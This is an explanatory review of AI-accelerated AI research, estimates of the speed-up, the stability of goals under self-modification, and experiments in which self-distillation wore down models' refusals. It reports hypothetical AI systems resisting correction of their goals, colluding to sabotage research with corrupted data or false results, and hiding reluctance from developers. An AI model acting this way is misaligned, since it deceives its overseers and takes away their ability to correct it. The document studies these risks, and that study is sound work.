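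Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these judgments. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's grounds for crediting AI with most of the speed-up and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and its staff saw far more than any other outsider has. But METR acknowledges that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

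Anthropic's figures for its own acceleration are similar. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The small gap below 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains in ability. In late September, the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These figures aren't independent of METR's, since they come from the same company and partly from the same data.

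### Other explanations for the speed-up

The graph of scores can be interpreted in more than one way. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models rule that out, because their scores keep rising quickly after the jump. But dprkay found that a jump combined with a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. The jump might come from training a larger model, which would leave a smaller acceleration to attribute to AI.

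The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a similar speed-up had happened before. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024 and also links it to reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their improvement sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI had, only later.

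If so, AI's share of the speed-up could be far below 80 percent. The timing fits METR's view that other causes were at work in late 2025, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't count against this explanation, which involves a better training method rather than more chips. However, two changes of the same size can have different causes, and METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning that should have helped it check. METR's conclusion is presumably in the part that Anthropic redacted.

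Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a different problem, the role of computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, progress becomes 2.1 times faster if labour quadruples and compute stays the same, or if labour and compute both increase 2.1 times. On this reasoning, AI's labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

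METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this point either, because experiments are a separate use of chips. But Tadepalli's estimate depends on Anthropic having acted on the incentive, which the scarcity of chips may have made difficult. How to assign the credit is also partly a matter of choice. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also caused that part of the speed-up, but by way of the slower loop through money and hardware.

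### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The argument begins with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the two multiply, their percentage growth rates roughly add. If each used to supply half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share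 of it.

Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour to improve algorithms. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and combine as in the σ = 1 case in the previous section. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

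Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies offset the growing difficulty of research by hiring people and buying chips at a fairly steady rate. To sustain a faster pace, research labour has to grow faster too, and since hiring hasn't sped up much, AI has to supply the difference. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI must be making researchers around ten times faster, as if each had ten days to work for every calendar day. This is worth more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

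The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps of the calculation to several of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms previously accounted for half of the growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Speed-up in capability progress | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Speed-up needed in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative estimate) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
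| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95 percent interval) | 4.6 | 21 |

If AI caused only 80 percent of the acceleration in the main estimate, 7.8 falls to about 6.

The amount of labour required also depends on how easily labour and computing power can substitute for each other. If substitution were easier, with σ = 2, the main estimate would require 5.5 times as much labour. With σ = 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because research effort could never more than double. Tadepalli's point lowers the figure further, to 2.8 times as much labour if computing power for experiments had grown in the same proportion.

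Cotra finds it encouraging that the tenfold estimate is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. That agreement is only weak evidence, because people judge their own productivity poorly. Still, a speed-up well above twofold seems likely if METR is right about both the pace and the cause. Tenfold is one plausible value in a range from about threefold to over twentyfold.

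### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's published pretraining losses for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, are a separate sign of acceleration. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case code from OpenAI's codebase. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it is useful for testing whether the recent gains come only from reinforcement learning.

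Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured on the usual logarithmic scale, the probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 17 percent a year after it. At these rates, OpenAI made more progress in the nine months after February than in the previous three years.

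The sevenfold change may look much larger than the doubling at Anthropic because the old rate was unusually slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, fixing the problem let the company benefit from two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described the model released around the time of the change as two years of research coming to fruition.

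If the delay began in early 2024, the fair comparison is the average rate from then until November 2026. That average is roughly 0.06 a year, about 2.7 times the old rate instead of 7.1. Some of the remaining increase would come from the extra computing power, so these data alone can't show how much AI contributed.

The fall in loss did not produce an equally sharp rise in measured ability. OpenAI's models show no comparable break on two capability indexes, one of them Epoch AI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text while they work on a problem. A model could then become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tasks that reward long reasoning. If that is right, a faster fall in loss doesn't translate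 directly into models that are better at AI research, which the feedback loop depends on.

### Has the loop begun to sustain itself?

In September, before METR published its assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rises about 9 percent for each point on the capability index, below the 15 percent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. They based the 9 percent on how much engineers said AI had sped them up, so Cotra's tenfold figure is a natural comparison.

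Anthropic's models gained about 29 points in the year after October 2025. If AI had given researchers no speed-up at the start of that year and a tenfold one at the end, the average gain would be 8 percent a point. At 15 percent a point, the speed-up would have reached 58-fold. So even Cotra's figure, which seems to point to a much stronger loop, leaves the average close to the September estimate. The speed-up was large, but so was the rise in ability that produced it. (This treats points on Anthropic's version of the index as equivalent to points on the original.)

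But an average can hide a recent change. If the speed-up went from threefold to tenfold over the last eight points, the gain would be 16 percent a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues already had evidence that the figure was rising, and METR's view that AI became the main cause only after late 2025 also suggests a rise. Settling the matter would require a month-by-month record of how much AI helped, which Anthropic may have but which isn't public.

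The threshold could also have moved. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, first author of the network model described earlier, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The second looks only slightly stronger, since a doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still come later. The third may be a little stronger too, because advances such as reinforcement learning made progress easier. If each unit of effort brings more progress, a gain of less than 15 percent per point would be enough to sustain acceleration.

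Davidson therefore regards METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. The distinction matters because even a loop that is bound to fade can begin with a large speed-up. In the earlier example of a fading loop, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, a tenfold rise in research labour would immediately make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which is within the range Cotra infers for Anthropic, but progress would then gradually slow down.

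Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power during its acceleration, and nobody has tested whether the acceleration would continue without these additions. Outsiders can watch whether the pace keeps rising. METR's main estimate compares two average rates, and a single change from 15 to 29 points a year could be either a one-time improvement or the early part of a continuing acceleration. A further rise to 40 or 50 points a year would be much harder to explain as a one-time improvement, especially if computing power had not grown any faster.

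### Forecasts from these data

Most forecasts that followed METR's assessment assume that the acceleration will continue. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz finds that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and that a similar extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

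Recent forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast, which is a reason to take the short forecasts seriously. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the short forecasts extend about a year of data from a single company into a period when the remaining work would be different. Todd's extrapolation, for instance, requires AI to take over choosing research questions about as fast as it took over coding, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were worst at choosing when to abandon an idea.

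## Would a self-improving system keep its goals?

If AI systems come to choose research questions as well as write code, their goals will influence what the next systems are like. Long before this was a practical concern, theorists asked whether a self-improving system would keep its goals. The classic answer is yes, because the system would have a reason to protect them. This argument holds for an ideal agent, which has one clearly written goal and never chooses badly. Real systems make mistakes and pick up their goals in training, so the argument may not hold for them.

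### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves and to keep their goals while doing so.

The agent in this argument picks the actions it expects to serve its goal best. Rewriting its own code is an important action because it affects everything the agent does from then on. A faster algorithm would help for as long as the agent exists, but a change of goal would keep doing damage by the standard of its current goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro describes an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that can foresee this won't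 make the change, and will try to stop anyone else from making it. In a later version of the argument, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists even a change that would have it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to need. In a conflict, an agent might give itself a real desire to retaliate however much it harms itself, then reveal this to its opponent, since a threat it can't withdraw may deter an attack. A bankrupt agent might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one might accept a partial change of goals to avoid destruction. These cases fit the general argument because the agent changes its goal only when it expects the change to serve its original goal.

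Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it doesn't. They say an agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to achieve it, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is never neglecting a goal it has. This seems right about the word "irrational", but it matters less for predicting what a machine will do. If a system compares actions by their expected effect on its present goal, it will usually give a low score to dropping that goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found that rational choice does favour preserving those desires.

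### Three ways to score the future

The case for stability therefore depends on how the system compares actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out the conditions mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agent has a utility function, u, which scores each course of events between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. Its first utility function is u₁, the next is u₂, and so on. The history hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

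A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then:

E[u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + …]

A realistic agent scores every step with the function it has now, and takes into account how rewriting itself will change its behaviour:

E[u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …]

An ignorant agent also uses its present function throughout, but predicts its future actions as if rewriting itself had no effect on them.

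Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent now gets a point for each win and expects to win 50 of its next 100 games. After the replacement, it would get a point for every game whatever happened. It would have no reason to play well, and might win only two. The three agents would compare their options as follows, ignoring the discount γ:

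| Agent | Expected score if it keeps its goal | Expected score if it switches to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | 50 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent makes the switch. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is the best policy by its own standard, because no policy can score higher than the maximum at every step. Afterwards, it might care only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing the function back. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it could accidentally rewrite itself into something that plays badly. The realistic agent keeps its goal. They also prove that if the first version of a realistic agent chooses perfectly, every later version will also act perfectly by the original utility function.

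Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that a certain agent wouldn't change its utility function. That proof relied on a rule that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Even an ignorant agent could satisfy this rule, since it expects no gain from modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues dropped the rule. Their realistic agent can break ties in any way and still makes only harmless changes. The Gödel machine, which judges every rewrite by its existing utility function, is an agent of this kind.

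The theorem applies to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reported wins that never happened. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad utility functions. If the developers make a mistake in u₁ and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they intend the function to change as the agent learns more about what people want, the agent will have a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. A safe system would have to keep its goals when it modifies itself but let people change them, and the realistic agent does only the first.

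### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues' result also assumes an agent that always chooses the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined four imperfections an agent might have. The resulting misalignment doesn't grow over time if the agent has values slightly different from people's, an inaccurate model of the world, or the wrong discount factor. But it may grow exponentially if the agent sometimes fails to choose the best action.

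This makes sense because choosing a successor is also an action. An agent with slightly wrong values but perfect judgement will build a successor with the same values, so the error doesn't grow. But an agent with imperfect judgement may choose a successor with slightly worse judgement, which is then more likely to choose badly itself. If the shortfall in judgement doubled with each rewrite, it would grow from 0.1 percent to 51 percent after nine rewrites. The theorem guarantees nothing for real agents, which all have imperfect judgement, though they needn't deteriorate this fast or at all, since people or tests could correct them along the way.

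An online essay, *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, describes how an agent's goals could drift without any single step looking like a mistake. In game theory, a Schelling point is an option people naturally settle on without negotiating. Suppose an agent is reluctant to hurt people, and this slows it down because it has to check its plans for possible harm. The agent is confident that a version with 95 percent of its reluctance would still never hurt anyone, so it makes that change and intends to stop there. But the new version decides whether to make the next change. It is slightly less reluctant, so it accepts another 5 percent cut, which leaves 90.25 percent of the original reluctance, a level the first agent never judged safe. If every version reasons the same way, less than half of the original reluctance is left after 14 rounds.

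The harm might not appear for many rounds, perhaps only once the system can do something its earlier versions couldn't. It would then be hard to trace the harm to the change that began the process. The essay considers a rule against changing the same value twice in a row and rejects it, because a later version could return to that value at any time. A better rule might be to measure every change against the original agent instead of the latest one. That would stop the slide in the example, but only if the reluctance can be measured and later versions still follow the rule.

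One reader of the essay objected that almost any AI would itself want to avoid such drift, which removes some of the burden from its developers. This is Omohundro's argument again, and it is a good reason to expect a capable agent to watch for Schelling shifts. The author replied that an agent of roughly human intelligence might still wrongly think a small change was safe. It would have to predict how a more intelligent version of itself would feel about the next change, and the one after that. People already find it hard to predict how a small change in their own values would affect their later choices.

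### Trusting a smarter successor

If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on its goals intact and nobody corrects failures, the goals have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred generations. A mathematical proof doesn't become less certain with each generation, so some theorists hoped to build agents that would create a successor only after proving it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if each agent passes it on to the next, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

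Suppose that an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance, because if it could, it would hardly need the successor. It needs a general argument, and an obvious one is available:

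1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The second step fails because T can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Suppose T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T can also prove that 0 = 1 is false, it could then prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which would amount to proving its own consistency. Gödel showed that no consistent system rich enough for arithmetic can do this. Löb's theorem extends the result to every statement: T can prove "if T proves this, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, means that the agent could approve its successor only by proving the safety of each possible action itself, which is what it was trying to avoid.

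A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so an agent could trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. But that successor's own successor would have to reason in a still weaker system, and so on. Each generation could prove less than the one before, whereas self-improvement should make successors more capable. An agent that began with a hundred levels of strength could have only a hundred generations of descendants.

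A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide to the draft, suggested that each agent only needs to check that its successor obeys the same rules. This would avoid the obstacle, but the agents could never improve their logic. Each agent would also build its successor without a proof that following the rules leads to safe actions.

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace proof with probability, since Löb's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is only, say, 99.9 percent sure of its own reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an earlier agent trusts a later one if it wouldn't prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. These agents use updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to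 commit to in advance.

In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a complete plan at the start, covering every situation it might meet. If rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks, then any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative without it, so the agent never has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent makes only one decision and there is no later agent for it to trust. A useful result has to cover an agent that can't predict what its successor will do.

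Another version chooses each action separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the chance that it chooses green the other time is less than one in three, red has the higher expected payoff. An agent with this weakness would have a reason to rewrite itself.

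Demski and colleagues show that the agent has no such reason if several assumptions hold. The agent must face no coordination problem of this kind, and each self-modification must change its response to only one situation. The agent must also know how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They call their results mathematical sketches, and expect even the improved versions they have in mind to be "woefully unrealistic".

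Current AI systems don't prove that their successors are safe, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't block the loop in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on tests instead. But this means self-improvement is going ahead without the guarantee these theorists were looking for. When an agent relies on tests, small risks can still add up over many generations.

### Goals that training leaves behind

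Everything so far assumes that the agent has a utility function it can inspect and copy. Training a language model for some objective, such as a high score from a grader, leaves only tendencies in its weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls the training algorithm the base optimizer. This algorithm may produce a network that itself searches possible plans for one that does well by some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and it calls the problem of making the network's objective match the training objective inner alignment.

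The goal a system learns can differ from the goal its developers intended, because many goals lead to the same behaviour during training. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest, although half of them were now worthless. It had learned to value keys at least as much as chests. Training couldn't have corrected this, because collecting keys had always led to more reward.

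Giving a successor the same training objective may not preserve an AI's goals. Salib imagines an AI that learned to value bending metal into the right shape because developers rewarded it for making paper clips. It trains a better successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting metal is more efficient and comes to value that instead. It does better on the training objective but fails by the standard of the first AI's learned goal. The first AI can't copy just its goal into the successor either, because the goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody, including the AI, knows how to read. It could copy all its weights, but the copy would be no more capable than the original.

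Some learned goals may survive this process better than others. Concern for people could change slightly in each new system, because training has to produce it again from imperfect examples. Acquiring resources or building tools is useful for so many tasks that each round of training is likely to reward it again. Over several generations, systems might therefore keep the tendencies that help with almost everything and lose the more specific ones their developers cared about.

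### Goals that change on reflection

A learned goal can also change after training, as a system gains new information or notices that its goals conflict. Suppose a model has learned both to be honest and to spare people's feelings. When these goals conflicted, it may have favored different ones in different situations. If it then thinks carefully about how they fit together, perhaps while helping to design its successor, it might adopt a principle that neither it nor its developers held before.

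Another reader of the Schelling shifts essay argued that some change of this kind should be expected and may be right. If an agent gives up a value because it conflicts with others it cares about more, perhaps the original value was a mistake. People have improved their values this way, for example by coming to reject slavery. But an AI could also regard a change for the worse as moral progress, and its developers might have trouble telling the difference. The reader also thought that preventing all drift might require giving up some of the system's generality.

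There is a tentative mathematical argument that such changes might eventually die down. Suppose an agent's goal is to bring about growth, joy and choice for all sentient beings, and also to improve this goal in keeping with its spirit. The improved goal contains the same instruction, so it leads to another improvement, and so on. The goals might get closer and closer to a limit, which would be a goal that improves into itself. Ordinary set theory doesn't allow an object to contain itself in this way, but a consistent variant does. The argument includes a measure of distance under which the sequence of goals might converge, but doesn't prove that it would.

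If it did converge, a very capable mind that had been through many rounds of improvement could expect its next version to have nearly the same goals. That would be little comfort to people, because the early rounds might change the goals a great deal. The Koch snowflake, a fractal, follows a similar pattern. It begins as a triangle, and each round adds smaller triangles along its edges. The first round adds a third to the original area and the second adds 15 percent, but the tenth adds only about 0.02 percent. By then the shape hardly changes, but it is 60 percent larger than the original triangle and no longer looks like one. In the same way, goals that began close to human ones could become stable only after they had changed into something people would not recognise. The argument gives no reason to think this would be avoided.

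### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that if passing on goals is so difficult, an AI that understood the difficulty might avoid building a successor. The usual argument for AI risk is that a more capable system with different goals is dangerous to the people who build it. For the same reasons, such a system would be dangerous to an AI that built it.

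Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI systems, recognising that an improved system might have different goals, and aligning that system with its own goals. Salib expects AI to recognise the risk first, because this requires only a basic understanding of agents and goals. Improving AI also takes expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because most ways of making a capable system don't produce an aligned one. Human experience fits this order, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI develops in the same order, the first systems able to improve themselves will understand the risk but not yet know how to avoid it. Salib therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would plateau at roughly human-level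 ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

Salib considers safer forms of self-improvement but doubts that they avoid the problem. An AI could run many copies of itself, but if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy would try to do the bending and become a rival. Moving to faster hardware without changing its weights would be less risky, but it might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and thinking much faster could also lead to new goals.

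No plateau has appeared so far, and progress at Anthropic has probably sped up. This doesn't refute Salib's account of what an AI would want, because present systems may still fall short of average human ability in some kinds of work, and they do AI research because companies assign it to them. Salib acknowledges in a footnote that people might use tool-like systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement. But the feedback loop works much the same whether the AI or a company wants the next system. If an agent's only goal is to finish its assigned task, and that task is to speed up a training run, it has no reason to care what the trained model will value.

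An agent with more durable goals might object to building its successor, but its developers could retrain it or use another model. They would favour models that do the work, so the AI systems that build successors would tend to be those that don't mind doing so, or that mind but don't show it.

Competition could also lead a reluctant AI to build a successor. In an invented example, an AI expects to achieve 60 percent of its goals if nobody builds a successor, 40 percent if it builds one that it can only partly align, and 5 percent if a rival builds one first. It does better by building one if the chance that a rival will do so is above about 36 percent. Salib recognises this problem but thinks that AI systems might solve it more easily than people do, because there could be very few of them at first, they might be able to show one another their code, and identical copies could predict one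 another's choices. They might even agree to corrupt data, add bugs to code or produce false results to stop people from building better AI.

That last possibility might slow the loop, but developers would have little reason to welcome it. An AI that sabotaged research to protect its goals would be deceiving the people responsible for it. It would also be as hard to correct as to replace, because the motive that might make it refuse to build a successor would also make it resist changes to its own goals, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does.

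### Better data or better algorithms

Developers will probably keep the loop going regardless of the AI's preferences, so the effect on goals may depend on which kind of improvements the AI makes. In a GPT-4-era research agenda on supervising AI systems that improve other AI systems, Pope, Dudney and Engeler tentatively argue that improving training data is riskier than improving training algorithms.

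Their main reason is that a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. Changing the text a model learns from could easily make it more hostile to its users. A new network architecture is unlikely to have that effect, though it may learn faster or use less memory. They see a similar pattern in people, whose values now change mainly through culture rather than through evolution of the brain. They also expect existing safety training to keep working, perhaps after some adjustment, when developers switch to a better algorithm.

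A model might clean up its own training text by removing whatever it considers "factually implausible". If it's slightly biased against some group of people, it will remove too many favourable texts about them. The next model learns from what remains, so it starts out more biased and removes even more. Suppose half the texts about the group are favourable at first, and each round wrongly removes 10 percent of the remaining favourable texts and none of the others. Even if the filter's bias never grew, only about 26 percent of the remaining texts would be favourable after ten rounds. Pope and colleagues expect that any mild preference or belief could spread in the same way, including a taste for one style of writing.

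The meaning of words could shift too, which would matter because developers control models largely through language. Pope and colleagues cite a case in which reinforcement learning on maths problems made a model's final answers more accurate but introduced more mistakes into its written reasoning. If this happened over many generations, people would find it harder to work out why a model made a decision and to give it useful feedback.

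Their remaining reason is weaker now than when they gave it. They argued that AI was much closer to automating work on data than work on algorithms, but systems such as AlphaEvolve have since found better algorithms. The two kinds of work have also become harder to separate. Pope and colleagues count the loss function as part of the algorithm, and say that most past improvements to algorithms were neutral about values. That is plausible for a faster way of multiplying matrices, but much less so for a new method of grading a model's answers in reinforcement learning, because the grades determine which of its own attempts the model learns from. An AI that redesigns the grader is therefore also changing the training data, even if it doesn't edit any text.

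## Do models drift when they learn from their own or each other's work?

The filter that makes its training text more biased with every round is a thought experiment, but since 2025 researchers have run similar loops and measured the drift. In some, a model trains on its own or another model's output, which changes its weights. In others, the weights stay fixed, and an agent relies on notes and tools it saved earlier, or on a record of what it or another agent has done. Behaviour can drift in all these cases, but the drift sometimes levels off within a few turns, and much of it is in what a model refuses to do rather than in its goals.

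### How praise can wear down refusals

In self-distillation, a model learns to do without a hint that is normally useful, such as a worked solution. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) tests what repeated self-distillation does to a safe model when the hints, such as "Excellent" or "I like owls", have no useful content.

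The experiment started with 20 harmful requests and two models, Phi-4 and Qwen3, with 14 billion weights each. Both models initially refused or safely answered all 20. In the version of the loop with the largest effect, the model was given a request and the hint, and wrote an answer. The training algorithm then adjusted the weights slightly, so that the probabilities the model gave to the words of that answer without the hint moved closer to those it gave with the hint. The adjusted model then answered the next request, again with the hint, and so on.

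Phi-4 complied with 26 percent of the harmful requests in a separate benchmark before training, and with 94 percent after four passes through the 20 requests with the hint "Excellent". Qwen3's compliance rose from 31 to 97 percent after six passes. With the control hint, "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. Both models did as well as before on school maths problems and at following instructions, so a developer who tested only their abilities would have missed the change.

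Abdel Sadek and colleagues took these figures from the stage of each training run at which the model scored highest for harmful compliance on validation questions while its answers were still coherent. With more training, the answers turned into nonsense. The effect was smaller when the model wrote its answers without seeing the hint and the hint affected only the probabilities it learned from. In that version, compliance with "Excellent" reached 47 to 57 percent.

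Drift appeared only when the teacher changed along with the student. Self-distillation did not raise compliance when the teacher kept its original weights, and ordinary training on the same 20 safe answers slightly reduced it, so the safe answers weren't the cause.

Suppose a model opens 1 percent of its answers cheerfully, and the hint raises the odds of a cheerful opening by a tenth. If the teacher never changes, the student matches it at 1.1 percent and stops changing. But if each student becomes the next teacher, the hint raises the odds by another tenth every round. Nothing reverses these small increases, so after 48 rounds about half of all answers open cheerfully.

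Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect something similar. The probabilities changed most for the first few words of an answer, and earlier research had found that safety training mainly affects those words. A model that no longer opens with a refusal is presumably more likely to help. However, before any training, both harmless hints had left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so the loop did not just amplify a visible increase in compliance. It is still unknown why these hints have this effect.

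A more realistic version replaced the fixed hint with feedback from a simulated user, another model instructed to be positive and to accept refusals. Although the simulated user praised Qwen3's first refusals, compliance rose from 31 to as much as 55 percent. However, the simulated user had to praise every response, so it also praised unsafe answers once they appeared, where a real user might have objected.

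Whether misalignment appears depends heavily on the prompts. Early tests that used random harmless prompts instead of harmful requests produced no misalignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could produce it with harmless prompts alone, but only by selecting prompts that would have this effect. A company that self-distils a model on ordinary questions therefore needn't expect the model to stop refusing harmful requests, but it can't rule out the problem by checking that each prompt looks innocent.

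Larger models did worse. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, compliance fell slightly in the smallest and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. This may be partly because the small models complied more to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to anything in their input, including the hint.

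Each round of this loop makes one small adjustment to the weights, and the strongest results took only 80 to 120 rounds. The experiment therefore shows drift within a short training run, not across a hundred generations of finished models. Between generations, a developer could test the model and repeat its safety training.

Self-training on harmless tasks can also make a model less safe, even when nobody chose the tasks to have that effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had learned by solving coding problems they invented themselves. All of them became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. Several had started from a pretrained model that had not been through the usual safety training, so their refusals were probably weak from the start. But an agent that had learned to use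 a computer by practising on its own failures also became less cautious and clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before the practice.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

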